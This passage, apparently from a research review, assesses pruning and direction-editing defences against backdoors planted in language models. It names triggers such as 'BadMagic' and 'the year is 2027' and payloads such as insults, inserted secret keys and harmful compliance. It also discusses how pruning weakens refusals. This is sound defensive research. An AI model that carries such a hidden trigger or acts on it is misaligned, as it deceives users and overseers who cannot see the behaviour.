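Yu and colleagues also conclude that the backdoor is separate from the model's normal abilities, but their figures make this doubtful. They searched for a second set of neurons, one that can produce the backdoor behaviour when everything else is switched off. On Llama, this set contained about 1.7% of the neurons, and its overlap with the cleaned model was also 1.70%. If both percentages count neurons in the same way, nearly the whole set was still present after the backdoor was removed. The neurons that pruning must remove would then be almost entirely different from those that can produce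 the backdoor behaviour on their own.

The benchmarks don't settle this question either, because they test mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, while a backdoor that causes refusals is more likely to share neurons with the model's ability to refuse harmful requests. Testing that ability after pruning would be closer to what Lasnier and colleagues did with French and German.

The two studies may both be right. Gaperon acquired its backdoors during pre-training, alongside its knowledge of languages, while Yu and colleagues added theirs to a finished model by fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. They also searched for a set of units based on its combined effect. Ranking heads one at a time can miss units that matter only together, and ranking them by attention may be worse, judging by the BERT models that kept most of the backdoor after all their drifting heads were removed.

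### Why a single direction can be impossible to prune

A direction is a simple object, but it need not line up with the units that pruning removes. Take a residual stream with 4,096 entries, as in Llama-2-7B, and a backdoor direction b of length 1 spread evenly over them. Each entry of b is then 1/64 or −1/64, and its square is 1/4,096. Zeroing four entries removes

4 × 1/4,096 ≈ 0.1%

of the squared length. Removing half of it would mean zeroing 2,048 entries, along with half of everything else in the stream. Subtracting the component along b, by replacing each vector x with x − (b · x)b, removes all of it and leaves the other 4,095 dimensions unchanged.

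This calculation covers entries of the residual stream, which some of the earlier trials pruned as "output neurons". Hidden feed-forward neurons differ because each can write to every entry at once. The table shows the effect of pruning in three invented cases, each with a direction spread evenly over 4,096 entries.

| Hidden neurons that write the direction | Zeroing 4 entries removes | Pruning the 4 most important hidden neurons removes |
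| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 neuron | 0.1% | 100% |
| 100 neurons, equally | 0.1% | 4% |
| 10,000 neurons, equally | 0.1% | 0.04% |

Even when a backdoor lies along one direction, whether neuron pruning will work depends on how many neurons and heads write to that direction.

### NEEDLE's results compared with other defences

NEEDLE, Kim and colleagues' method, avoids this problem by stopping every head and neuron in layers 12 to 34 from writing along the backdoor direction. It uses a separate direction for each layer.

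Kim and colleagues tested each of their three payloads (insult, refusal and inserted key) with two triggers on Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. The table gives the mean attack success rate (ASR) over the six attacks and the average relative loss on benchmarks of general ability. A negative loss means an improvement over the backdoored model.

| Defence | Needs the trigger? | ASR, Gemma / Qwen | Loss of ability, Gemma / Qwen |
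| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% / 5.0% | 0.5% / 0.7% |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger inserted | Yes | 29.4% / 29.6% | −0.7% / −1.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No | 69.3% / 65.4% | −0.8% / −2.0% |
| CROW | No | 5.0% / 63.3% | 14.8% / 4.5% |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.6% / 27.8% | −1.6% / −3.9% |

CROW fine-tunes the model with a penalty that keeps the internal vectors of neighbouring layers similar. It nearly matched NEEDLE's attack success rate on Gemma but reduced the model's ability much more. Three of the fine-tuning defences improved the benchmark scores, perhaps because they repaired damage from the backdoor training.

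The fairest comparison for NEEDLE is with fine-tuning that also uses the trigger, which adds the trigger to 100 ordinary prompts and trains the model to answer normally. NEEDLE's mean ASR is lower only because of the attacks that insert a key into code, where this fine-tuning left an ASR of 84% to 92%. On the other four attacks, fine-tuning left a mean ASR of 0.3% on Gemma and 0.5% on Qwen, compared with 2.5% and 7.5% for NEEDLE.

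The failure on code probably occurred because Kim and colleagues used general instructions for the fine-tuning in every case. They used coding prompts to find NEEDLE's direction for the code attacks, so fine-tuning on coding prompts with the trigger inserted would be a fairer test.

NEEDLE is clearly safer than fine-tuning with the trigger. On the backdoors that cause refusals, NEEDLE raised the share of harmful replies to harmful requests by 2 to 9 percentage points, compared with 12 to 19 for fine-tuning.

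### What the direction contains

Kim and colleagues translated the backdoor directions into words. The direction for the insult payload gave "stupid" and "idiot", and the one for the code payload gave "KEY" and "SECRET". Some directions also gave pieces of the trigger "BadMagic". The directions therefore seem to represent mostly the payload and partly the trigger. This helps stop the backdoor, but the edited model may also be less able to write such words when a user legitimately asks for them.

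The direction was also easier to detect at some positions than at others. When Kim and colleagues estimated it from the last token of the prompt and removed it without protecting refusal, the ASR was still 100% on Gemma and 9% on Qwen. When they estimated it from all the tokens of the reply, the ASR was 5.5% on Gemma and 2.5% on Qwen. The Gaperon backdoor passes through a single position, but it only has to make the model start the text in another language.

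On Gemma with the insult payload, editing all the layers instead of only the later ones lowered the attack success rate from 3% to 0% but raised the loss of ability from 0.2% to about 4%. The early layers seem to contribute little to this backdoor beyond what editing the later layers already removes.

Kim and colleagues planted most of their backdoors with a small adapter, which can change the weights in only a few independent ways. To test whether this is why a single direction works, they also planted the insult backdoor by training all the weights. NEEDLE still reduced its ASR from 100% to 5% on Gemma and 2% on Qwen, so the adapter can't be the whole explanation.

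These backdoors overlap with refusal much as backdoors in Gaperon overlap with language. The table shows how much of the backdoor direction lies within the four refusal directions that NEEDLE protects, on a scale from 0 to 1. A random direction in these models would score about 0.04.

| Payload | Overlap with refusal, Gemma / Qwen | Highest ASR after NEEDLE, Gemma / Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Key in code | 0.19 / 0.17 | 0% / 0% |
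| Insult | 0.40 / 0.59 | 3.0% / 2.0% |
| Refusal | 0.62 / 0.86 | 6.5% / 15.5% |

Backdoors with more overlap were harder to remove, although three payloads are too few to establish a rule. Pruning would probably lead to the same conflict because it can't separate the two parts of a neuron's output.

Kim and colleagues present NEEDLE as a second step, for use after another method has found the trigger and how the attacker inserts it. If the candidate trigger is false, such as a generic jailbreak, NEEDLE would compute a direction for something other than the backdoor.

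### How the planting method affects the location

Some attacks store part of the backdoor in the trigger word's embedding. Pruning can't remove this part and can only remove the heads and neurons that carry its effect to the output. In the attack of Kurita and colleagues, the embedding of the trigger word "cf" resembles those of positive words, so some of these heads and neurons probably also process genuine praise. Resetting the embedding would be simpler, but the defender would have to know which word to reset.

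Layer-wise poisoning trains every layer to respond to the trigger, so pruning a few heads or neurons in one part of the network leaves other layers that can still produce the target label. This is consistent with PURE's poor results against the attack when the attacker had the user's dataset.

Neuron pruning seems best suited to attacks that edit feed-forward matrices, and DeCNIP did well against them by damping about 0.1% of neurons. But an edit to a single matrix can slightly change the weights of thousands of neurons in one layer, and pruning works only if a few of those neurons account for most of the backdoor's effect.

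An attacker can also confine a backdoor to the same head position in every layer, together with the matching parts of the feed-forward blocks. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe such an attack in *Pruning and Malicious Injection*, which keeps these parts separate from the rest of the model. Pruning them should remove the backdoor with little effect on the model's normal performance, since the clean model doesn't use them. Yet they report that the backdoor survives Fine-Pruning, even though the head is designed to stay inactive on clean inputs, so a pruning rule can miss even a small, separate backdoor.

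None of these studies planted the same trigger and payload in the same model by several methods and then traced each version. Some of the differences in location may therefore come from the trigger, the payload or the model rather than the planting method. For example, Gaperon's backdoors may share heads with ordinary language use because the models learned them during pre-training, or because their payload is a change of language. Planting the same language switch in a clean model by fine-tuning would help separate these explanations.

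## What pruning costs in general language ability

Pruning is a useful defence only if it removes the backdoor before it destroys the model's other abilities. It often seemed to do so in the trials on BERT, where accuracy usually fell by only one or two percentage points. But those trials measured accuracy on the classifier's own task, which is a poor guide to how pruning affects a model that answers questions, writes code or refuses harmful requests. Tests of those abilities often show much larger losses.

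### Why accuracy on SST-2 hides damage

SST-2 has only two classes, so guessing gets about half of the texts right, and a model can classify many of the rest from words such as "dull" or "brilliant". A model can so lose much of its knowledge and reasoning ability with little effect on its score. PURE and the strategies of Chapagain and colleagues also fine-tune the pruned model on SST-2 before testing it, which hides more of the damage by restoring the one ability that the test measures.

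After gradient-based pruning, BERT still classified over 91% of the texts correctly in a test with two sentiment labels. When Li and colleagues applied the same pruning rule to backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the average score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, fell from 49.0% to 12.4%. The models and their training differ too much to compare these results directly, but the sentiment test could not have revealed a loss of this kind.

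Multiple-choice tests can hide damage too. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that zeroing certain individual weights in OLMo-7B raised perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024. This means that the average probability the model gave to the correct next token fell from about 1 in 10 to about 1 in 42,000. Yet accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%.

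This can happen because the test only compares a few fixed answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 1 in 1,000 and each wrong one 1 in 100,000. If damage reduces these probabilities to 1 in a billion and 1 in 10 billion, the model still picks the correct answer, but it would almost never write that answer itself.

A multiple-choice score also includes the points that guessing would earn. To remove them, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, calculate

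retention = (score after pruning − chance) / (score before pruning − chance)

MMLU tests knowledge with four-option questions, so guessing scores 0.25 on average. The pruned Llama-3.2-1B fell from 0.32 to about 0.24, losing all of its measured advantage over guessing. It kept 76% of its original score, but that percentage understates the loss because it includes points the model could get by guessing.

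### Heads that older models could spare

The idea that transformers can lose many attention heads with little loss of performance comes from two 2019 papers. Michel and colleagues found that a translation model could do without up to 20% of its heads, and BERT without up to 40%. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues pruned 38 of the 48 encoder heads in an English–Russian translation model while continuing to train it. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell by only 0.15 points.

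The heads that survived longest in the second study mostly had specialised roles, such as attending to a neighbouring word or to a verb's object. Another specialised head attended mainly to the rarest words in a sentence. If a classifier has such a head, a backdoor could use it to detect a trigger like "cf", and the head would still be useful on clean text.

Both studies measured performance on the task the model was trained for. In a general chat model, a head that contributes nothing to translation may be essential for arithmetic.

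### What current models lose

Dhoka and colleagues pruned four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters and measured six abilities. They removed whole layers, choosing those whose output differed least from their input. This is cruder than pruning single heads or neurons, but it shows which abilities break first. The models lost between an eighth and a quarter of their layers:

| Ability | Share of the original score kept | Share kept after subtracting chance |
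| --- | --- | --- |
| Calling software functions correctly | 0–5% | 0–5% |
| Mathematics | 0–7% | 0–7% |
| Producing structured data | 4–49% | 4–49% |
| Following instructions | 20–66% | 20–66% |
| Knowledge and safety | 57–87% | −5% to 68% |

Function calling and mathematics collapsed in all four models. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost nearly all of its ability in both after only 4 of its 28 layers were removed. One likely reason is that these tasks need many correct steps in a row. A pruned model that gets each step right 90% of the time still answers nine out of ten one-step questions correctly, but it completes a 20-step answer without an error only 12% of the time.

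Fine-tuning after pruning repairs some of the damage. Training on a million tokens brought the pruned Llama back to about 83% of its original scores on average. But mathematics recovered slowly, and in three of the four models it benefited from several times more training. Dhoka and colleagues chose training examples that resemble the tests, so abilities they neither trained nor tested may have recovered less. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), pruned models still wrote code with undefined variables and unbalanced parentheses after fine-tuning.

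Pruning can also make reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, fail in a way that short tests don't detect. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) reports that pruned reasoning models repeat themselves and fail to commit to a final answer, even after reaching the correct one. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) describes the same problem in a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many alternative feed-forward blocks and uses only some of them for each token. With 64 of the 256 blocks left in each layer, the model repeated the same text until it reached the length limit.

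Large cuts sometimes do less harm. The same paper cites earlier work in which removing half the experts barely affected code generation. *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025) reports that reasoning models can keep up to 95% of their accuracy on mathematics and code after losing half their weights, if the pruning method accounts for the model's own chains of thought. A defender who measures neurons only on short clean prompts lacks this safeguard for long reasoning.

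### A few units that models can't spare

Which units are pruned can affect language ability far more than how many are pruned. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of units whose removal destroys a model. They added random noise to the input 100 times and ranked units by how much their activations changed on average. They then zeroed the top-ranked units one after another until perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

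Zeroing between 3 and 45 units was enough to severely damage language ability in each of 21 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-72B, zeroing three units raised perplexity from about 10 to 22,400. After this kind of pruning, that model and two others of about 70 billion parameters scored zero on all seven benchmarks, which included tests of knowledge, code and mathematics.

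The damage can also come without warning. Llama-3.2-1B has four such units. Its perplexity started at 17.9 and never rose above 25 when Qin and colleagues zeroed any three of them, but zeroing all four raised it to 1.6 million. Because a small loss so far doesn't mean the next will be small, a defender who prunes gradually should test the model after every step and keep a copy of the previous version.

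Most of these units are outputs of the down matrix. Qin and colleagues describe the effect of zeroing units in the gate and up matrices as mild, but zeroing the ten highest-ranked of them raised the perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B from 17.9 to 73.6. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports that removing five gate neurons was enough to break the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B, while InstructBLIP, a similar model, broke only after losing at least 1,200.

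A pruning rule is unlikely to remove such units by accident. In the 70-billion-parameter models, zeroing up to 1,000 random units raised perplexity only gradually. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) found a similar contrast in models trained for one task. Removing the 5% of neurons most relevant to the task nearly destroyed performance, while removing the least relevant neurons lowered it only gradually, even when 35% were removed.

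The risk is greater for a rule based on large changes in activation, such as DeCNIP's, which compares prompts with and without a trigger-like string. Units that react strongly to any disturbance may also react strongly to the string, even if the backdoor doesn't use them.

### ToxScreen's pruning sweep

Hughes and colleagues tested whether a backdoor disappears before general ability does. They expected it to, because a model learns general skills from varied data and probably stores them in many places, while it learns a backdoor from a small, narrow set of examples.

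The ToxScreen benchmark contains roughly 800 backdoored versions of six chat models. The payload makes the model comply with harmful requests, label harmful prompts as safe, reply in a very negative tone, or speak negatively about one named person. The triggers include the word "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", references to Joe Biden, and rewriting in Gen-Z slang. Any discussion of the named person triggers the payload aimed at them. Poisoned examples made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data, and each configuration has a matching model trained without poisoned examples.

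Hughes and colleagues pruned every backdoored model in five ways: by removing attention heads, feed-forward layers, the smallest weights in the whole model, the smallest weights in each layer, or random weights. For each method, they measured the attack success rate (ASR) and MMLU score of the unpruned model and of versions pruned by 10%, 50% and 90%.

The table gives the average results at 50%. The last two columns show how much of the original ASR and of the original above-chance MMLU score remained, taking 0.58 as the unpruned MMLU score throughout.

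| Payload and what they pruned | ASR before → after | MMLU after | ASR kept | MMLU above chance kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compliance, heads | 21 → 10% | 0.43–0.45 | 48% | 55–61% |
| Compliance, feed-forward layers | 21 → 7% | 0.43–0.45 | 33% | 55–61% |
| Compliance, weights across the model | 21 → 2% | 0.30 | 10% | 15% |
| Negative tone, heads or feed-forward layers | 46 → 26% | 0.44 | 57% | 58% |

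Chance on MMLU is 0.25, so a model whose score fell from 0.58 to 0.44 kept 0.19/0.33, or 58%, of its above-chance score. Hughes and colleagues put the share at about 75% for the compliance backdoors because they didn't subtract chance. Subtracting it makes the advantage of pruning smaller. Compliance backdoors still weakened faster than knowledge, most clearly when the researchers removed feed-forward layers, but the models lost about 40% of their measurable knowledge and a third to a half of the attack's success remained. The backdoor that changes tone weakened at almost exactly the same rate as knowledge.

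Several of these models comply with some harmful requests even without the trigger, so the backdoor does not account for all of the compliance ASR. If this happened for 5% of requests both before and after pruning, the backdoor's contribution would have fallen from 16 points to 5 or 2, which makes pruning look more effective. But general damage to the model can lower the ASR without removing the backdoor. Reporting compliance without the trigger at each pruning level would help separate these effects.

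The averages also combine very different backdoors. The strongest compliance backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B had an ASR of 82%, while the strongest in Qwen3-4B had an ASR of only 22%. An average that starts at 21% must include many weak backdoors, which may be easier to remove than the ones that would worry a defender most.

At 90% pruning, the ASR for negative tone rose to between 61% and 81%, while MMLU fell to 0.24. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the backdoor persisted and in some cases grew stronger. A simpler possible explanation is that a model this badly damaged probably writes mostly nonsense, and the language model that judges tone may rate some of it as strongly negative. If so, the pruned model's output would be rated negative almost as often without the trigger.

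The sweep has no points between 10% and 50%, where a good compromise could lie. It also doesn't target the units that the backdoor uses, so a better way of choosing which units to prune could still remove the backdoor while preserving general ability.

### Damping neurons instead of removing them

DeCNIP chooses its neurons much more narrowly, and its results are the best evidence that a defender can remove a backdoor with little loss of general ability. Li and colleagues measured that ability with HumanEval and with MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4o scores from 1 to 10. Each cell in the table gives the MT-Bench score followed by the percentage of HumanEval problems solved. The figures are averages over four attacks, recalculated where a published average doesn't match the individual results. Wanda is the general pruning method that doesn't target backdoors.

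| Model | No defence | Wanda | PURE | Gradient | DeCNIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.38 / 11.3 | 4.98 / 4.1 | 3.05 / 1.2 | 3.21 / 0.5 | 6.19 / 10.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.89 / 49.0 | 7.04 / 2.2 | 3.34 / 0.6 | 2.97 / 12.4 | 7.24 / 47.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8.33 / 45.9 | 8.15 / 43.6 | 4.05 / 19.7 | 4.14 / 22.9 | 8.08 / 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.23 / 74.8 | 5.93 / 45.0 | 5.09 / 16.4 | 5.01 / 16.7 | 7.66 / 73.4 |
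| Qwen3-8B | 7.27 / 80.8 | 3.69 / 39.2 | 3.36 / 16.1 | 3.56 / 25.4 | 7.09 / 79.2 |

DeCNIP never lowered HumanEval scores by more than 3 points on average, and its largest loss on MT-Bench was 8%. The two head-pruning methods severely damaged every model. Some of this damage may come from the way Li and colleagues adapted those methods to generative models.

One benchmark isn't enough to measure the damage from pruning. On Llama-3.1, Wanda lowered the conversation score by only 11% but destroyed nearly all of the model's ability to write code. On Gemma-2, Wanda did little harm to conversation or coding.

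Li and colleagues also had a language model score replies to 2,000 everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. DeCNIP changed this score by less than 2 points on every model. But gradient pruning also barely lowered it on Llama-3.1, from 73.9% to 73.4%, although conversation and coding had collapsed, so the score seems to be a poor test of damage. The published figures for PURE are also doubtful, because 12 of the 20 exactly match those for quantization, an unrelated defence.

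DeCNIP does little harm to general ability only if the marked neurons keep some of their strength. Li and colleagues varied the damping factor from 0 (full pruning) to 1 (no change) on three models with the VPI backdoor. Each cell gives the ASR followed by the HumanEval score, both in percent.

| Damping factor | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1 / 0.5 | 0.4 / 0.9 | 4.2 / 1.6 |
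| 0.01 | 0.3 / 4.5 | 2.4 / 1.3 | 4.7 / 12.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 / 47.9 | 4.7 / 79.3 | 4.8 / 57.4 |
| 0.25 | 1.8 / 48.5 | 41.7 / 79.5 | 8.6 / 59.1 |
| 0.5 | 15.3 / 48.8 | 68.5 / 80.2 | 15.0 / 59.2 |
| 1 | 86.5 / 48.9 | 78.5 / 81.0 | 26.5 / 60.4 |

Pruning neurons completely, with a scaling factor of 0, removed the backdoor from Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 but also nearly all of their ability to write code, even though it affected only about 0.1% of neurons. Scaling those neurons by 0.1 instead restored almost the whole coding score and kept the attack success rate (ASR) below 5%. The safe range is narrow on Qwen3, where a factor of 0.25 let the ASR rise to 42%.

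The paper states two different defaults, 0.1 in the text and 0.01 in the settings table. Anyone who used the value in the table would get a model that can hardly write code. Li and colleagues almost certainly used 0.1, because their main results for these models and this attack match the row for that value.

A defender can find a suitable factor without knowing the trigger. They could start at 0 and raise the factor until coding and conversation recover, then stop, because raising it further only restores more of the backdoor. Among the values in the table, this procedure selects 0.1 for all three models.

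The marked neurons may include some of the critical units that Qin and colleagues describe, which would explain why removing so few does so much damage. This overlap would also fit the earlier finding that DeCNIP works less well when it doesn't change the down matrix, which contains most critical units. Comparing the marked neurons with the critical units in the same model would show whether they overlap.

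### Conflicting results for Wanda

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) also tested Wanda in *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences. They pruned Llama-2-7B-Chat by zeroing four weights in every group of eight. Five attacks planted backdoors that make the model refuse ordinary requests, and five planted backdoors that make it comply with harmful ones.

Pruning reduced the average ASR of the refusal backdoors from 84.1% to 27.2%, but raised perplexity from 7.7 to 11.9. Fine-tuning on 100 clean examples left a higher ASR of 38.0% but didn't raise perplexity. CROW reduced the ASR to 4.7% without changing perplexity.

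For the compliance backdoors, the benchmark lists a fall in ASR from 96.1% to 85.7%. Even this small improvement is probably an error, because the five "no defence" figures are identical to those given elsewhere in the paper for a different payload, sentiment misclassification. The paper's own results for compliance backdoors on this model average 84.2%, so pruning apparently had no effect on them.

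In the DeCNIP trial, Wanda gave a very different result on the same model. With the VPI trigger, pruning lowered the ASR for harmful compliance from 87.8% to 18.8%, while *BackdoorLLM* reports 81.8% after pruning. Each group trained its own backdoors, and their test requests differed. They may also have pruned different amounts or judged success differently. The DeCNIP trial, for example, would not count an attack as successful if the model agreed to help but then wrote nonsense.

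Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that refusal backdoors are easier to remove because they always produce much the same reply. Another possible explanation is that pruning makes the model less likely to refuse any request, which would weaken a backdoor that makes the model refuse but not one that makes it comply.

### Whether pruning weakens refusals

Several studies suggest that general pruning weakens a model's refusals of harmful requests. In the trial by Dhoka and colleagues, the models kept 29% to 64% of their safety score after subtracting chance. This score combines refusing unsafe requests with answering harmless ones, so it doesn't show which got worse. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) offers more direct evidence. Protecting the parts of the network that refusals depend on led to refusal rates up to 50% higher than ordinary pruning did with the same amount of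 computation.

Refusals may be vulnerable to pruning because they depend on few neurons. To reduce this dependence, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, gradually removed the neurons most important for safety while fine-tuning the rest of the model to take over their role. The resulting models withstood pruning-based attacks much better and kept most of their general abilities.

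*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found no small set of essential components. Removing 30 components that had seemed critical for safety left a genuine refusal rate of 32.5%, compared with 32.6% after removing random ones. Pruning with Wanda still damaged refusals in these models, with a sharp change between 30% and 50% sparsity. Heavy pruning can therefore damage refusals even when they don't depend on a few particular units.

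Pruning can also make a model refuse more often if it targets harmful behaviour. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), removing parts linked to unsafe replies raised the refusal rate on one set of prompts from 55.7% to 93.2%. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a similar increase in models with safety training, but a decrease in models without it. DeCNIP may work partly in this way.

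Evaluations of a backdoor defence should therefore report how often the pruned model complies with harmful requests that contain no trigger and how often it refuses harmless ones. The study of vision-language models also separates genuine refusals from incoherent replies, either of which can produce an ASR near zero.
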